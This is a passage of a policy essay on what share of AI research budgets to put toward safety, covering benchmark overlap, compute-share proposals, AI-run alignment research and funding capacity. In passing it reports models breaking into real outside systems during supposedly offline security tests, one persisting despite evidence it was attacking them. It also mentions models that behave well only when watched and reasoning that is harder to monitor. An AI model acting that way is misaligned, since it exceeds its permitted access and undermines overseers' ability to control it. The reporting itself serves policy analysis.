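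If a bank uses a second AI model to catch hidden flaws in a first model's code before the code runs, this is safety work by any definition. But the first model's developer can also train it on the second model's criticisms, in place of feedback from human graders who can no longer follow the code, which makes it a better programmer. Both uses need nearly the same research, so an official who must classify a grant in advance has little basis for choosing a category. The research also becomes more commercially valuable as models surpass their human graders, which is when its safety value should be greatest.

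### Which safety tests track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the first systematic attempt to measure how much safety tests overlap with general capability. The title is their word for passing off capability gains as safety progress. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled them so that every test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most across the models. This sum is each model's capability score, and it captures about 71 percent of the variation in the results.

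They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test, with every safety test scored so that higher means safer. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. Ren and colleagues call anything under 40 percent low. For comparison, the capability tests correlate with each other at 67.5 percent on average.

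| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −28% to −43% |
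| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

GPQA is in the table because researchers use it in experiments on scalable oversight. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks track capability closely enough to allow safetywashing.

Whether progress on safety appears to track capabilities can depend on the metric. Calibration, for example, is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 90 percent of the time and always reports 90 percent. But on the Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, the first model gets 0.24 and the second gets 0.09, because the formula also rewards accuracy. Ren and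 colleagues found that in chat models the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure that isolates calibration.

These results don't directly support the objection to the ratio, though. They show that more capable models score higher on many safety tests, while the objection is that safety work produces more capable models. A high correlation on GPQA shows that better models answer more science questions, but not whether a new oversight method helps a person get the truth out of a model that knows more science than they do. Half of the benchmarks also doesn't mean half of the money, and the study leaves out fields without established benchmarks, such as interpretability.

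The study by Ren and colleagues shows that a funder can't use many of the usual safety scores to check what safety money has bought, since a developer can raise them by training a larger model. The study says capability work ends up with a safety label because it comes from a safety team, the company wants to look responsible, or the researcher wants a grant. A ratio target would give companies and grant applicants another reason to use the label.

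Later studies have mostly confirmed that the relation between safety and capability scores depends on the test. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability scores than to scores on other tests of the same kind. The relation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, as it was for sycophancy in the earlier study. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they refuse harmless ones, measured something more distinct from capability.

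One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may say John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. A company could therefore improve its public record on bias by improving its model's reasoning.

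They also found that safety tests with the same stated subject often rank models quite differently. A concept like bias may have several parts that don't vary together, so they don't conclude that the tests are bad. But the finding means that "safety" is not a single quantity whose progress a government could compare with its spending.

Capability seems to explain less about how models behave as agents, carrying out tasks with tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares up to 22 models' scores on two knowledge tests with their behaviour. Knowledge had a 60 percent correlation with success on ordinary customer-service tasks, −44 percent with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 8 percent with resisting jailbreaks. The two safety correlations were unstable, moving to −16 and 34 percent when the group grew to about 40 models, and the paper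 describes the work as exploratory. Models with similar knowledge scores but different makers also differed in safety, as would be expected if developers' own safety efforts matter, though the study can't show that those efforts were the cause.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed at safety made agents much less vulnerable than would be expected from general scaling. So some safety spending makes agents less vulnerable than capability spending alone would.

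### Judging research by its effect on the balance

If labels and scores are unreliable, a funder could instead ask how each piece of research affects both safety and capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed this in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), two years before they co-wrote the safetywashing study. They call the unintended capability gains from safety work "capabilities externalities", and they ask researchers to measure how much a method improves both its safety goal, such as resistance to attacks, and general performance, such as accuracy on a standard image test. Research counts as an improvement if it raises safety relative to capability, and more cautious researchers can aim for no capability gain at all.

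Suppose two methods each raise a model's resistance to attacks from 60 to 80 percent, but the first leaves its score on general tests at 70 while the second raises it to 78. Hendrycks and Mazeika would prefer the first, because a more capable model may avoid more accidents but can also do more damage, so the net effect of the second is unclear. Their own example is anomaly detection, the spotting of inputs or behaviour unlike anything the system has encountered before. More accurate models are better at it by default, but researchers have also found methods that improve it with little effect on accuracy.

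One objection is that researchers need more capable systems to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems don't require them, and that safety researchers can let the rest of the field advance capabilities and use the results later. Christiano's experience supports both sides. He thinks the great majority of effective safety work will happen on systems close to the dangerous level, but the follow-up to RLHF had to wait for larger models that others would have built anyway.

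RLHF also illustrates a bigger weakness of the test. The test would catch a method that raises a model's general test scores, but the alleged harm of RLHF came mostly through a popular product, new investment and a race between companies. Christiano describes OpenAI's model trained with full RLHF as a modest improvement over a version trained without it. A reviewer who applied the test in 2019 might well have approved the work, since no score on an image or language test would have predicted ChatGPT's commercial success.

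The test also doesn't show how to weigh a gain in safety against a gain in capability. If a project raises safety by 20 points on one scale and capability by 8 on another, someone has to decide whether the balance has improved. Still, a grant committee could ask applicants for both measurements, and it would learn more from them than from the word "safety" in a title. Hendrycks and Mazeika write about improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but they mean a ratio of results, which may not change when a government raises its ratio of safety to capability spending.

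### What the side effect does to the ratio

The simplest correction is to discount the safety share. If half of safety spending serves capabilities, a nominal safety share of 33 percent falls to 16.5 percent, and the ratio of safety to capability spending falls from about 1:2 to roughly 1:5. A funder who wanted a true share of one third would have to report two thirds.

This treats the money as if each half did a separate job. In reality one experiment can do both jobs, so a funder might get the full 33 units of safety work and some capability work as well. Let σ be the amount of capability spending that would advance capabilities as much as one unit of safety spending does. With a budget of 100 and a safety share of s percent, the effective capability effort is

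(100 − s) + σ · s.

The table shows this effort before and after a funder raises the safety share from 5 to 33 percent.

| σ | Capability effort at 5% | Capability effort at 33% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 67 | −29% |
| 0.2 | 96 | 73.6 | −23% |
| 0.5 | 97.5 | 83.5 | −14% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 105 | 133 | +27% |

Within a fixed budget, a higher safety share still slows capabilities unless safety work advances them at least as much per dollar as capability work does. That seems unlikely on average, even if Habryka is right that it was true of RLHF, where a small team's work may have had an effect worth billions. If safety work does advance capabilities less on average, the objection weakens the case for a ratio target but doesn't defeat it. Averages can mislead, however, because one safety method with a very large effect on capabilities could outweigh many projects with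 none, and nobody can reliably identify that method in advance.

The effect is different when a government adds new safety money and leaves capability spending alone. At σ = 0.5, an extra 10 units buys 10 units of safety work and 5 units' worth of capability progress. The ratio improves, but the new money also makes capabilities arrive sooner. Someone who thinks safety researchers need time more than anything else could reasonably oppose such a grant.

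### A minimum share for published safety research

All these corrections require someone to judge how far a project serves each purpose. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested a way for regulators to avoid most of that judgment. Companies would have to use a minimum share of their compute for safety research and publish the results, or donate the compute to safety non-profits. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work, and would not have to decide whether each experiment was about safety.

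The AI Futures Project proposes that companies reserve a minimum share of their compute for safety research and publish the results. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum would start near 5 percent, low enough that little harm would follow if companies used all of it for capabilities. Companies would publish all results by default, and all code except for approved exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold more, but the auditors would make sure that any capability progress was published. Once the scheme was producing safety progress without too much capability progress, the minimum would rise to about 25 percent.

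The stated drawback of openness is that it may make the research less relevant. A company won't want to use its best code and algorithms in experiments that it has to publish, so its safety researchers may end up studying systems unlike the ones it sells. That is a serious loss if the dangerous behaviour appears only in the newest models. The group therefore regards a second design as competitive, in which companies could keep their safety research private. Auditors would confirm that it was safety research and estimate how much it would improve the company's models, and the government would adjust the minimum to match. Auditors would then have to make the judgment that publication was supposed to make unnecessary.

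Publishing safety research also doesn't stop it from advancing capabilities. The full proposal reserves 70 percent of compute for serving customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5 percent of compute for capability research. That implies a σ of 0.2, the same value Gan tested, but it doubles the effective capability effort from 5 to 10 percent of compute because the safety budget is five times as large as the capability budget.

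Publishing research lets rivals use it, which should discourage companies from disguising capability work as safety. But the history of RLHF suggests that this effect is weaker than the simple argument about shared benefits implies. OpenAI published the method years before ChatGPT, and its rivals could have used it, yet OpenAI still gained a great deal from being first with a product. A company with better engineers or more customers can profit from results that everyone can read.

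The proposal is less useful for public budgets. University researchers already publish their capability work and win jobs and prizes for it, so a publication rule gives them no reason to prefer safety. A government that funds them still has to choose the projects itself. It could ask for both of Hendrycks and Mazeika's measurements and favour work on problems that making models larger doesn't solve by itself, such as vulnerability to jailbreaks.

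## Capability investment that also improves safety

Capability spending can also make AI systems safer as a by-product. When it does, a low safety share understates how much safety a budget buys, and moving money from capability to safety improves safety less than it seems to.

People who argue that capability investment also improves safety point to at least four mechanisms. Safety researchers need strong models to study. Strong models can do safety research themselves. More capable models follow instructions better and make fewer mistakes. Public spending on computers, datasets and training courses helps both safety and capability researchers. A funder could accept any of these claims and still have no reason to spend more on capabilities.

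### Strong models to study

Some failures don't show up in weak models. Researchers can't learn much about what goes wrong ten hours into a task from a model that loses track after ten minutes. In 2026 Anthropic found that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. In its assessment of these incidents, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not alerted it to misbehaviour this serious, although it had seen milder forms in earlier tests.

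Small models are good enough for studying other failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) looked for training methods that reduce misbehaviour in small open models, and their best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But those larger models are still small by frontier standards, and an earlier Anthropic method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells.

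Safety researchers need strong models for some of their work, but as Hendrycks and Mazeika point out, they can use the ones that others build. The difficulty is getting access. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, the leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models. A university group that wants to do this research needs permission to use the models and enough compute to run its experiments. If its government pays for that access and compute, the money belongs in the numerator as safety spending. Paying to develop a stronger model would cost far more, and the group might still not get to use it.

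### Models that do safety research

The study by Chen and colleagues, which Anthropic released in August 2026, is also the best evidence that strong models can do safety research. The researchers had teams of AI agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, work on reducing ten kinds of failure. Four concern honesty: sycophancy, lying under pressure, making claims that a source doesn't support, and hiding uncertainty. Two involve an outsider manipulating the model, through a jailbreak or through instructions hidden in a document it reads. The remaining four are power-seeking, exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants, social bias, and privacy violations.

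Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and trained a small model with it for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public tests. The score on each test was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that the method closed. For example, if the untrained model was honest in 40 percent of cases and the trained model in 85 percent, the score was 75 percent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any fraction is zero, so improving on a single test wasn't enough. The researchers threw out any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also barred the agents from training a model to copy a stronger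 one.

For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on an extra test hidden from the agents. It closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

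Anthropic warns against directly comparing the agents' results with the humans'. The humans couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and reported the best. That inflates the agents' score even if all the methods are equally good. If scoring errors have a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), the highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods will score about 8 points too high, and the highest-scoring of four equally good human ideas about 3. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average over several runs, compared with an average of 20 percent for six human proposals. But Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one.

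Chen and colleagues conclude that people should choose or build the tests, agents should search for methods, and people should then refine what the agents find. This seems a fair conclusion, and the cost makes the arrangement attractive. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so running a team of five for the full 48 hours costs $960, not counting the chips it trains on. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

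Capability progress makes a dollar of safety spending go further, at least on failures that someone can already measure, but it does the same for capability spending. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

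Suppose a company spends 6 percent of its research budget on safety, a ratio of about 1 to 16. If AI makes safety work 3 times as productive and capability work 10 times as productive, the effective ratio falls to about 1 to 53, even though safety work has improved and the company has not moved any money.

Safety work could well be slower than capability work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute, explains why. Capability researchers can train a model, test it, and see whether the score went up. Nobody can safely test whether a very capable model would cause a disaster by giving it the chance, so safety researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what it implies. People often get such judgments wrong, and an AI trained to win their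 approval will tend to make the mistakes they don't notice.

Evidence can also mislead even when each piece is correct. If three tests each miss a dangerous model 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will miss it once in 1,000 cases. But if the same AI agents designed the tests and gave them the same blind spot, all three could miss it once in 10. A safety team that assumed independence would then understate the risk by a factor of 100.

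Bowkis and colleagues argue their case without measuring how often AI-run safety research goes wrong, and they accept that human research has some of the same problems. But the August study doesn't refute them, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests could score. They also say that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, since feedback on capability is easier to get. An earlier Anthropic experiment gave a mixed result for the same reason. It tested whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. AI agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's result and the ideal one, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

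Using strong models to do safety research requires some dedicated safety funding, because people have to build tests and find ways to check work they can't easily judge.

### Fewer mistakes

More capable models are more reliable at ordinary work. Over the past year, Anthropic's staff have had to correct Claude or take over from it less and less often. On the most open-ended tasks, another Claude model judged Claude successful 76 percent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. If a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes, fewer misread doses are a gain in safety that was not paid for out of a safety budget.

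But people give a reliable model more to do. If its error rate falls from 5 percent to 1 percent while its workload grows from 1,000 tasks to 10,000, errors double from 50 to 100. The tasks probably also become more important, since few people would let a model with a 5 percent error rate make payments.

Capability also doesn't prevent a model from doing harm while skilfully carrying out its task. In the security incidents, two models of about equal capability behaved differently. Claude Mythos 5 persisted despite strong evidence that it was attacking real systems. An internal research model eventually recognised that it was doing so and stopped, although Anthropic suspects that luck played a part. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions much less often, but still at rates that concern the company.

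Anthropic tentatively attributes this improvement to changes in its training, including more alignment training, rather than to the models' greater capability. It found no single cause of the original misbehaviour, but it has some experimental support for this explanation. If the explanation is right, much of the improvement came from safety spending and should not be counted as a by-product of capability spending. Anthropic has also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so a company that replaced single agents with teams would get a more capable system that behaved worse.

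### Shared public computers

For a government, the claim about shared infrastructure matters most, because a public computing centre can cost more than a whole research programme. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024, is a favourable case for this claim. It gives academic researchers access to computing and data. Its first call for applications, in the pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*, emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and gave other projects only secondary consideration.

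The 35 projects that won access in the first round don't all appear to be safety projects, although the call would suggest they were. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* mentions research on the safety of language models, but also a model for aquatic sciences and a way to identify agricultural pests. Argonne National Laboratory hosted three of the 35, which its *Argonne to support new AI for science projects* describes as stand-ins for large simulations, tools for climate research, and trustworthy AI for science. On a generous reading, one of those three is a safety project. Three projects at one laboratory are far too few to estimate the share among all 35, and a count of projects doesn't show how much computing time each one used.

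The safety share of NAIRR's first round is therefore somewhere between a few percent and a large majority. NSF's later totals of more than 600 projects and 6,000 students over the life of the programme don't narrow this range, because they don't separate out safety work. NSF could probably calculate a share from the data it holds, which its evaluation plan for 2026 calls "project mapping data". But the plan proposed evaluating the pilot in only one priority area, with trustworthy AI as one of the candidates.

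Even with good data, someone would have to classify the projects. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* highlights KnotGym, a virtual environment in which AI models try to tie and untie knots in images of ropes. The models managed simple untying but did worse as the knots became more complex. KnotGym would qualify as trustworthy AI because testing AI systems was the first aim on the original list, but it is also capability research because NSF expects the results to guide advances in robotics.

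Computers also differ from other infrastructure that "serves both kinds of work." An hour on a supercomputer goes to one project, so a public machine helps safety only if safety projects get time on it. A dataset can serve any number of projects at once, and a student who takes a machine learning course may go into either field. For compute, then, the claim that spending serves both kinds of work is mostly a matter of bookkeeping, because officials have to find the safety projects and count them.

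A government can avoid sorting safety spending from capability spending afterwards by setting the safety money aside in advance. According to the UK AI Security Institute, its Alignment Project, a research fund that also pays for compute, assessed each application for relevance before choosing its first 60 grants. Some of those grants may be poor, but the purpose of the compute is clear.

### New hazards

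A funder has to weigh all these gains against the dangers of more capable systems. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists four that grow with capability: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and AI research done by AI, which could make the others worse. Anthropic's warning is more credible because the company asks for legal limits on its own industry despite its commercial interest in capability progress, though rules that bind every developer can also benefit a market leader.

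The same ability often produces both the benefit and the hazard. A model that speeds up drug discovery can also make dangerous viruses easier to develop. Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and defenders now have trouble repairing them as fast as AI finds them. An attacker with a similar model would need only one unrepaired vulnerability.

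Supervision can also get worse as models improve. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. Anthropic likewise says improving its monitoring gets harder as models advance.

### Counting both directions

The discount in the previous section assumed that half of safety spending serves capabilities, which cut a nominal share of 33 percent to 16.5. Suppose now that a tenth of capability spending yields safety. With a budget of 100 and a nominal safety share of s, the effective safety effort is

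0.5 · s + 0.1 · (100 − s).

| Nominal safety share | From safety spending | From capability spending | Effective safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| 6% | 3 | 9.4 | 12.4 |
| 33% | 16.5 | 6.7 | 23.2 |

Suppose half of safety spending and a tenth of capability spending produce useful safety work. If 2 percent of the budget is labeled as safety, about nine tenths of the effective safety effort comes from capability spending. Raising the labeled share to 33 percent multiplies safety spending by more than 16 but only about doubles the effective effort. If a fifth of capability spending produced useful safety work, the same shift would raise the effective effort by less than half, from 20.6 to 29.9 percent of the budget. If half did, the shift would not change the effective effort.

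Nobody has measured the one-tenth figure, and it could easily be a hundredth or a quarter. The nominal share is therefore a poor guide to how much safety work a budget pays for in total. This is the objection's strongest point, and a government that publishes a safety share should admit it.

The formula also adds the two kinds of effort together as if one could replace the other. For example, customers notice whether models follow ordinary instructions, so companies will work on that problem anyway. But if capability spending does nothing to help detect models that behave well only when someone is watching, that problem gets at most 1 unit of effort at a nominal 2 percent and up to 16.5 at 33 percent. Schmidt Sciences similarly argues that companies often have less commercial reason to pay for basic safety science than for better products, especially when the benefits are spread widely or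 come late. AI agents don't remove this difference, since they need a test to improve on, and Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures often have none.

More capability spending makes the world safer only if it improves safety faster than it adds risk. The racing model of Jensen and colleagues can express this with one added term. In their model, the odds of avoiding a disaster are divided by performance^θ, where θ measures how quickly safety gets harder as models improve. The added term multiplies the odds by performance^κ, where κ measures how much improvements in models help with safety. If safety compute stays fixed and performance doubles, the odds change by a factor of 2^(κ − θ). With θ = 1 and κ = 0.4, odds of 3 to 1 fall to about 2 to 1, and the chance of avoiding a disaster drops from 75 to 66 percent. With κ = 1.2, the chance rises to about 78 percent, and a government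 could improve safety by funding only capabilities.

κ may well be larger than θ for everyday errors, but it probably isn't for the severe hazards, at least for now. Agents have sped up the safety work that is easy to score, but the most important judgments are hard to score. Developers report that supervision is getting harder, and the clearest recent improvement in behaviour seems to owe a lot to alignment training. This evidence comes mostly from two companies, and a breakthrough in checking AI-run research could change this conclusion.

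Even large incidental progress on safety doesn't always favour faster development. When Gan raises the share of safety learning that needs no dedicated compute from half to nine tenths, extra safety compute should always come at least partly from capability research, no matter how much compute customers could use later. Dedicated compute then adds little, and slowing down gives incidental learning more time.

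A government's position also differs from a company's because companies will keep producing incidental safety whatever the government does. If companies spend 10,000 units on capability and a government moves 30 units of its own from capability to safety, then on the table's assumptions the country loses 3 units of incidental safety and gains 15 of dedicated safety, while the companies' spending still yields 1,000 units of incidental safety. The government's 15 units add little to that total, so they are worth funding mainly if they go to problems that the companies' incidental safety doesn't reach.

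## How much new money the safety field can absorb

A government that wants to pay for the safety work companies neglect has to find people able to do it. If there are too few, it can raise its safety share and get little extra research.

The amount of new money a research field can use well in a given period is usually called its absorptive capacity. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal popularised the term in a 1990 paper about companies, where it meant a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, so a firm that has done its own research learns more from everyone else's. A research field's capacity also depends on earlier investment. If nobody trained safety researchers five years ago, the field can't use much more money well this year, but money spent this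 year raises the amount it can use later.

A safety project needs trained researchers, experienced people to supervise them, a proposal worth funding, compute, access to models, and someone at the funder to read the proposal. Whichever is scarcest limits how much new money the field can use well. If a field has 100 supervisors who can each guide four junior researchers, it can supervise only 400 juniors well, and using new money to hire 1,000 would leave them badly supervised.

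### People and money

Organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety had about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Around 600 did technical research, and that group had been growing by about 21 percent a year. The rest worked on policy, advocacy and similar things. The count is rough because it misses university researchers who do safety work without the label, includes at most a few dozen people from each big AI company, and probably overcounts staff at some broad institutes where only a fraction study advanced AI. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026.

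Funding has grown much faster than the workforce. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It says it is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 amount. If the workforce has grown by a quarter since the 2025 count, that is more than $700,000 per person from this one funder.

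The field won't spend all of that in 2026, since many grants cover several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be working against their users, is getting more than $70 million over two years.

Coefficient Giving has a lot of money it wants to spend, and it says the main obstacle is its own staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post for the foundation, estimates that a new grantmaker would distribute more than $30 million in the first year, and says that if the foundation hires one fewer person, that money usually sits in an account for another year. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates that about 30 of the foundation's staff work on AI safety grants, which at $1 billion a year is about $33 million each. Recruiters have a reason to stress the shortage, but the foundation has also closed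 an open call for proposals partly because it lacked the staff to run it.

A commenter on the recruitment post, who has sometimes made grants for another fund, named five organisations that he said could each use an extra $10 million, and asked why the money was not being spent. The writer answered that some groups were waiting to be reviewed, some had just received a grant, and some wanted money from other funders so as not to depend on one. The writer added that others could do some good with more money, but less per dollar than the foundation requires.

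That last reason matters most for a ratio target. How much a field can absorb depends on how good the work has to be. The safety field might do some good with $2 billion a year but have only $1 billion of work that meets Coefficient Giving's standard. A ratio target sets an amount of spending but not a standard, so an official who has to reach a ratio of one third by the end of the financial year may fund projects that a foundation with money to spare has turned down.

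### What applications to public programmes show

Public programmes look short of money by comparison. The British government's Alignment Project started in July 2025 with over £15 million. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7.5 percent of applicants. By then, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. An earlier British programme, on protecting infrastructure and public services from AI failures, was about as selective. The institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports over 300 applications for 20 grants of up to £200,000, at most £4 million in total.

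It is harder to say how much good work went unfunded. The average Alignment Project grant was about £450,000. At that size, funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals would have cost about £18 million, and funding all 740 or so rejected applications would have cost about £333 million. The cost of funding the worthwhile ones is probably much nearer £18 million, because the institute had already screened the applications for relevance, feasibility and the strength of the team. Researchers also send similar proposals to several funders, and new funding attracts applicants whose work is only loosely related. But the shortlist of 101 was probably also limited by how many proposals the institute's staff could handle, and some decent ones must have fallen just short.

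Good proposals also depend partly on the funder. The institute's staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers judged the full versions, and grant holders can discuss ideas with one of its alignment researchers. Few ministries have such staff, and a government without them would have to choose from the proposals as submitted.

In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second funding round, and the AI Security Institute said applications would open in the summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now says, without giving a reason, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. A mathematician who spent the spring preparing a proposal for the second round will have to find another funder or return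 to other work, and may be slower to respond to the next announcement.

### From 2 percent to one third

Suppose a government spends 1,000 units a year on AI research, 20 of them on safety. To raise safety's share to one third within the same budget, it would have to spend 333 units on it, nearly 17 times as much.

If a unit is £1 million, the extra is £313 million a year. That would pay for nearly 700 grants of the Alignment Project's average size, while the project rejected about 740 applications of every quality worldwide. If a researcher costs £250,000 a year, including overheads and a little compute (an invented figure), the extra money would pay for about 1,250 researchers, roughly twice the technical staff in the 2025 count. That is for one government with a fairly modest AI budget, and ten doing the same at once would need 12,500 researchers.

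The increase does not have to happen in one year. The table shows how fast safety spending would have to grow each year to rise from 2 percent to one third of the budget, both if the total budget stays flat and if it grows by 20 percent a year.

| Years to reach one third | Flat budget | Budget grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +155% | +207% |
| 5 | +76% | +111% |
| 10 | +32% | +59% |

At its past growth rate of 21 percent a year, the field's workforce would take about 15 years to become 17 times as large, so even the ten-year plan with a flat budget requires faster growth. Coefficient Giving's commitments, however, have grown by more than 76 percent a year for two years running, so funders can evidently commit money at that rate. It is too early to know what the money will produce.

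The best-known case of a science budget that rose quickly is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Congress doubled its budget between 1998 and 2003, from about $14 billion to about $27 billion. The budget grew about 15 percent a year, slower than anything in the table, in a field that already had tens of thousands of funded researchers and an established system of expert review. Universities hired people and built laboratories on the assumption that growth would continue. Then Congress held the budget roughly flat. The share of applications that won funding fell from about 30 percent in 2003 to about 20 percent in 2006, partly because many more people were applying and partly because much of the money was already committed to existing grants.

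Most of the damage seems to have come from the sudden stop, and a ratio target also has a stop built in. On the five-year plan with a flat budget, safety spending rises by 76 percent a year until it reaches one third, then stops growing. A doctoral student who starts in the first year, when money is plentiful, will be looking for a job at about the time growth ends.

Some of the new money would also go into higher pay for people already in the field. The economist Austan Goolsbee found this effect in American research in a 1998 paper. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the number of scientists and engineers grows only slowly when pay rises, so a significant part of any increase in government funding raises wages. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30 to 50 percent too high. The effect should be stronger in a field of 1,100 people than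 in all of science. If safety salaries doubled during the jump and all the money went to salaries, a government that spent 17 times as much would get 8.5 times as much work.

Higher pay would also attract some people, but the effect depends on where they come from. Goolsbee considered it a drawback that government funding also raises wages for private companies and so displaces some of their research. Someone who thinks AI capabilities are advancing too fast might consider this a benefit, because a researcher who leaves a capability team for a safety grant adds to safety work and slows capability work. But experienced safety supervisors are scarce, and the easiest ones for a ministry to recruit already work at other safety organisations, so hiring them adds no supervisors to the field.

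### A total that grows fourfold a year

Frontier developers' totals are growing quickly, unlike that of the government in the example, which is flat or grows slowly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. It rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch, a research group that Coefficient Giving also funds, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) cites testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

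If a company's compute spending quadruples every year and the share going to safety stays constant, its spending on safety compute also quadruples every year. After two years it is 16 times as high, almost the same increase as the government's.

Suppose half of Anthropic's compute spending goes on research (the true proportion isn't public). At the third-quarter rate, that is about $20 billion a year. The 6 percent that Anthropic reported for safety would then be worth $1.2 billion a year, more than the billion or so that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to the whole field. One third of research compute would be worth $6.7 billion. If growth continued, the 6 percent alone would be worth $4.8 billion after another year.

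If safety staff kept growing by 21 percent a year, compute per person would rise more than threefold annually. Teams could use some of that compute without extra effort, because running the same experiment on a bigger model takes more compute but no more people. A team that absorbed a fourfold increase this way would learn about as much as it did the year before, which may be enough if it only has to keep up with the models. It would need more people, or much more help from AI, to run four times as many experiments.

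Anthropic can't increase its compute fourfold every year indefinitely, because it would need a growing share of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

A milder problem is that public budgets can jump from year to year. Suppose the total includes public compute, and the government with 1,000 units spends another 500 on a supercomputer one year. A one-third share for safety would be 333 units the year before the purchase, 500 that year and 333 the year after. A safety programme can't hire people for just one year. A government could avoid this by measuring the share against a five-year average of the total.

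### Building capacity while spending

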